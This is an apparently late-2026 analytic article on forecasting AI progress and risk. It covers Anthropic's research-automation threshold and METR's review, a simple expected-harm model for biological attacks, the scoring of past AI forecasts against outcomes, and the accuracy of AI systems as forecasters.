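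Anthropic can continue training after crossing the threshold, but it plans to develop much stronger protection against theft, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, test its models for dangerous goals, and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. Its stricter recommendations for the whole industry include making a strong argument that even governments could not steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse one. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet these recommendations alone, because less careful competitors might then determine the pace of AI development.

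It is unclear whether the company has already crossed the threshold. METR estimates that its progress has become 1.9 times as fast, but the true figure could be above or below 2. METR's guess that AI alone accounts for a 1.7x speedup doesn't rule out a crossing, because the threshold requires only that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but she thinks, based on METR's findings, that it already has.

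METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July 2026, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. These conclusions are compatible because faster AI progress is a reason to expect more dangerous models soon, even though existing models may not be able to do much harm.

Some precautions take a long time, so a company may need to start before it reaches a threshold. Suppose preparing a year early costs $50 million, and being unprepared when it reaches the threshold would cost $1 billion. Starting early is worthwhile if the chance of reaching the threshold within the year is above 5% ($50 million divided by $1 billion). A forecaster who can distinguish a 2% chance from a 20% chance would help the company decide, even if she had no idea of the probability of extinction.

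### METR's objections to Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or the company's weaker models automating research. METR reviewed the argument and judged that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion.

METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. AI that greatly speeds up research could be dangerous even if people still do part of the work. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". It recommended surveying more people, offering more detailed answer options, and reporting other evidence that could reveal a change earlier.

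Outsiders could not check much of the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on unpublished material, including Anthropic's own tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had suggested that the model could not automate research, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so in any important field. The lack of public reports is useful evidence about a widely available model, but it would be much weaker evidence about a model used only inside a company, where automated research would probably begin.

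In February, Anthropic said it did not think Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A threshold gives people a clear rule for when to act, but someone still has to decide whether a model has reached it, and the company that decides also has the most to lose from concluding that it has.

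### Estimating the size of one kind of harm

To estimate the size of a harm, forecasters need to consider how often it might happen as well as how bad it would be. For biological attacks, a simple model is

expected deaths per year = people able to attempt an attack × share who try each year × chance of success × deaths per successful attack

AI could change several of these factors. One Anthropic threshold covers models that would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon. Such models would mainly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few hundred leading specialists whose expertise a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. These models could also increase the number of deaths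 per attack.

Suppose 1,000 people have the necessary skills, 1 in 100,000 of them tries each year, 10% of attempts succeed, and a successful attack kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 a year. If AI gives another 100,000 people enough skill for a 1% chance of success, and they are equally likely to try, they add 10,000 expected deaths a year, which brings the total to 11,000. The newcomers add more deaths than the original group because there are 100 times as many of them and their attempts are only a tenth as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good data on how many people would try.

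Researchers can also ask experts for the overall probability. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4% if there were also compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models.

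The last column of the table shows what these yearly figures imply if they stay the same for ten years.

| Assumption | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI lacks the ability | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI has the ability | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI has the ability, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

A forecaster can now include the date when AI gains the ability. If that happens halfway through the decade, the ten-year risk is 1 − 0.997^5 × 0.985^5, or 8.7%. If AI has the ability from the start, the risk is about 5 percentage points higher, at 14%. Introducing the safeguards would lower that 14% by about 10 points, so in this model the decision about safeguards matters more than a five-year difference in the date.

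The number of deaths is much less certain. The survey question covers only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, so an extra 1.2 percentage points of risk a year means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If such epidemics killed 10 million people on average, the figure would be 120,000. The survey gives only the 100,000 minimum, so to compare the harm with the cost of safeguards, a forecaster has to estimate how likely different death tolls above it are.

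Most of the experts thought AI would not have this ability until after 2030. Tests published in the spring of 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists. By the experts' conditional estimates, the yearly risk was therefore about five times as high as the estimate they gave without any assumption about AI. The experts might not have accepted that conclusion, because the test consisted of written questions, and an AI that answers them well may still be of limited help to someone with no laboratory experience.

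## Checking the forecasts against what happened

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. Forecasters did much better on some kinds of question than on others, so it is worth scoring forecasts of inputs, capabilities and effects on society separately.

### How to score a past forecast

Brier and logarithmic scores work for probabilities. For intervals, the scorer can count how many contain the true value. For a median, the scorer can measure the distance from the true value, on a logarithmic scale if the quantity grows exponentially. On that scale, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple when it grew ninefold predicted half of the growth.

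Another method compares the predicted date of an event with the actual date. In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, leading AI companies reached valuations of $500 billion in June 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), OpenAI reached that valuation by October. That was about six months after the scenario was published instead of two, so on this measure events moved at a third of the predicted pace.

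The scorer should also compare each forecast with a simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". If a forecaster is no more accurate than such rules, her judgement has added nothing.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline introduces a bias. In October 2026, a scorer can already see that some forecasts for the end of the year were too low, because AI has passed them, but can't confirm that others were too high until December. Early results therefore make forecasters look more cautious than they were.

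### Compute and spending

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

The tournament's median forecasts for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 were $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The first year to resolve in Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year* did so before the end of 2024, at $178 million, about five times the superforecasters' figure and three times the experts'. The median forecast among Metaculus users was $128 million, though some of them probably forecast later than the tournament's participants, with more information.

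Hadshar collected the participants' reasons for their forecasts. Some teams gave low figures because they thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others did so because they expected technology companies to cut spending, or thought a shortage of text would keep models small. Those with higher forecasts tended to follow Cotra's biological-anchors model, in which spending kept rising quickly.

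Forecasts that extended the trend in compute have been more accurate. For example, Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of large models in 2024 was almost exactly right. The AI Futures Project found that compute growth in 2025 mostly kept pace with *AI 2027*. The size of the largest training run may have been an exception, but it is hard to judge because developers keep it secret.

### Capabilities

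*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an early test by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters predicted far lower scores than AI systems achieved. By the second year the experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

The XPT had a similar result. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

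| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models caused all four outcomes, so the results amount to little more than one or two independent tests. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent would make the experts' forecasts 65 times better supported than the superforecasters', which overstates the evidence.

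Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where the experts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly will therefore look skilled at forecasting AI but not climate technology.

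Individual participants did not beat either of the simple rules, partly because many questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the monthly surveys are meant to record what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy think tanks. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see how their views change and eventually compare their accuracy on early questions with their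 views on later ones.

In the spring 2026 survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

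The experts' median implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is METR's long-run pace. At the recent pace of one doubling every 105 days, the record would reach about 8 hours by the end of the year. The experts seem to have expected the older, slower trend to return.

The experts made a larger error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was real but less dramatic than the percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved 3 of the 15.

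LEAP's longer-term forecasts cannot be scored yet. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expects this to happen in 2050 if it does. This forecast is about the panel's future opinion, which may be wrong. Answers to such questions are also easy to misreport. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found that the institute had misdescribed the answers to one such question, and the institute revised its report.

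Todd (2026), one of the panelists, graded his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, though the later score may not be exactly comparable because Epoch AI has corrected errors in many of the problems. He also predicted a 6-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, and that forecast was on track in October.

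Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress sped up in 2024, but he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misjudged low scores. On the S-curve used for capability indices, going from 2% to 4% takes nearly as much extra ability as going from 10% to 20%, but a forecaster who sees only a two-point gain will expect another small one. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

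Forecasters missed most badly on research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave a 5% chance that it would happen that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

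A survey from the end of 2024 did better. In it, 421 people forecast AI progress for the coming year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
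| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

Two of the five median forecasts were almost exactly right. On Cybench, many forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and some thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected higher scores than models achieved. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained the shortfall, but the later check described above found many serious faults, which could have lowered scores.

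Cotra came third in that survey. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she graded ten predictions for 2026. Each of five fields had an easier prediction, with a probability of about 80%, and a harder one, with a probability of about 20%. By August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in that year's mathematical olympiad. It had not organized a wedding, and she was not sure whether it could organize a child's birthday party. She judged that milestones overall were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

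### Effects on society

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion.

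Revenue also grew faster than forecast in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue at the end of the year, but the companies had $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* had the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

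Forecasts of employment and economic growth have been about right. Todd and most other forecasters expected that AI would not have a large effect on either by now, and it hasn't had one. This success is weak evidence of who understands AI best, because people with very different views made the same prediction.

Some forecasters expected the public to react sooner than it did. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

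That survey also addressed danger more directly than most. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for a model's ability to act independently, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30% chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised that rating too. According to Epoch AI, many had not expected models to give real help to people without expertise. These ratings describe what a model might enable, so the result does not show whether forecasters can predict actual harm.

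### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027* made predictions on topics ranging from chips to Chinese policy. In early 2026 its authors compared 15 numerical predictions with events and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged within each category before averaging across categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

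An error in the original scenario's published chart of time horizons also affected the grade. Horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the chart, but at 104% of the pace the model actually implied.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. This does not necessarily mean that AI sped up, because they had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. One of these was that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%, but the best score by then was 74.5%.

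Several other developments were behind the scenario's predictions for mid-2026. China had not merged its AI projects under state direction, and AI companies had weaker security than the scenario described. The prediction about public attention to AI was the furthest off. The top American company's lead was at most two months, not the predicted three to nine.

Kokotajlo turns the grade into a forecast by stretching the rest of the scenario. A milestone that the scenario places 20 months after publication would take 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace, arriving in July 2027, or 33 months at 60%, arriving in early 2028. This assumes that the pace stays constant, but the scenario's later stages depend on AI speeding up research, and its early stages provide little evidence about that speedup. The authors also graded their own predictions, and some grades required judgement.

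*Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as still undecided, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade away.

### What the errors have in common

Most of the large underestimates came from expecting rapid growth to slow down. XPT participants thought spending had levelled off, LEAP panelists seem to have gone back to an older trend when forecasting time horizons, and survey respondents expected too little revenue growth. People who extended recent trends generally did better, but they still missed changes in the pace of growth. For example, the AI Futures Project's model assigned a very low probability to the acceleration that METR reported in November 2026.

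The overestimates were more often about what people and institutions would do, such as how much the public would worry and how well companies would protect their models. The main exception is revenue, which depends on customers but still grew faster than expected.

A forecaster can use her past errors to correct her next forecast. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast implied that revenue would grow 2.5-fold from its true starting point, but it actually grew 4.75-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual growth was 1.7 times the median forecast. If a respondent with the same error now expects revenue to triple, a full correction gives 3^1.7, or 6.5-fold growth. Correcting by half gives 3^1.35, or 4.4-fold growth.

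The half correction is often safer, because one year of revenue at three companies is a small sample, and a single cause, such as unexpectedly good programming tools, could have raised revenue at all three. She can also keep her median and raise the upper end of her interval.

Before correcting a forecast, she should check whether it already includes the correction. Todd had moved to the faster trend by the end of 2025, so adjusting for his earlier caution would correct for it twice. She should also correct each kind of forecast separately, because forecasts of public concern need the opposite correction from forecasts of revenue.

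Cotra gives another reason for not raising her probabilities for extreme events in proportion to the early arrival of her milestones. She had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, and AI is unusually good at such tasks.

### Why a good record does not validate a risk estimate

The XPT's organizers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term estimates to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

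Similarly, the 2025 survey found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can disagree about what next year's scores mean even when they agree on what the scores will be. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects transformative systems fairly soon, and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who has argued that they are decades away.

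Benchmark results mostly test the early steps in forecasts that go from chips to harm. A sceptic who has been surprised several times by fast progress may expect a dangerous capability much sooner and still think it very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Another forecaster may think a catastrophe is likely once the capability arrives, and benchmark results don't show which of them is right.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four platforms. The forecasts matched how often events happened in most subjects, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential ones. General skill at forecasting therefore does not guarantee accurate forecasts on a particular subject, such as AI.

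The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The results will show whether accuracy on eight-year forecasts predicts people's views on long-term risk any better than accuracy on two- or three-year forecasts.

### AI systems as forecasters

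AI systems now answer ordinary forecasting questions about as well as skilled people. The best evidence comes from questions that were still open when the systems answered them, because the answer to an older question may appear in a model's training data or search results. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of open questions, some based on data series such as share prices and others taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

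In July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform and market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

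The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise do better. It also notes that when GPT-4.5 could see market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, so a system may score well mainly by copying. These objections are reasonable, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome.

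Metaculus avoids the old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.935), with an implied 95% interval of about six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so choosing good bots still matters. People took the top four individual places. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led the bot team by 20 points.

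These questions resolve within months. A forecaster estimating AI risk more often needs to know how likely harm would be if AI gained a certain capability. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

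Causal questions are harder still. Companies may adopt a safety rule because their models are already dangerous, in which case accidents could be more common among companies with the rule even if it prevents some. To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the danger, a forecaster can estimate the outcome under every combination of the relevant conditions. The conditional-trees project asked people about sixteen combinations of four events. Ten yes/no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but feasible for an AI. To test whether the answers are accurate, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

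AI systems have also tended to underestimate AI progress, as people have, though Alexander notes that some experts do not think there is a real problem. For now, a forecaster could use an AI system to estimate next year's chip sales or benchmark scores and compare the answer with a trend line. If she asks it about a catastrophe by 2100, she should at least check that its conditional probabilities average back to its overall estimate, although an estimate that passes this check could still be wrong.
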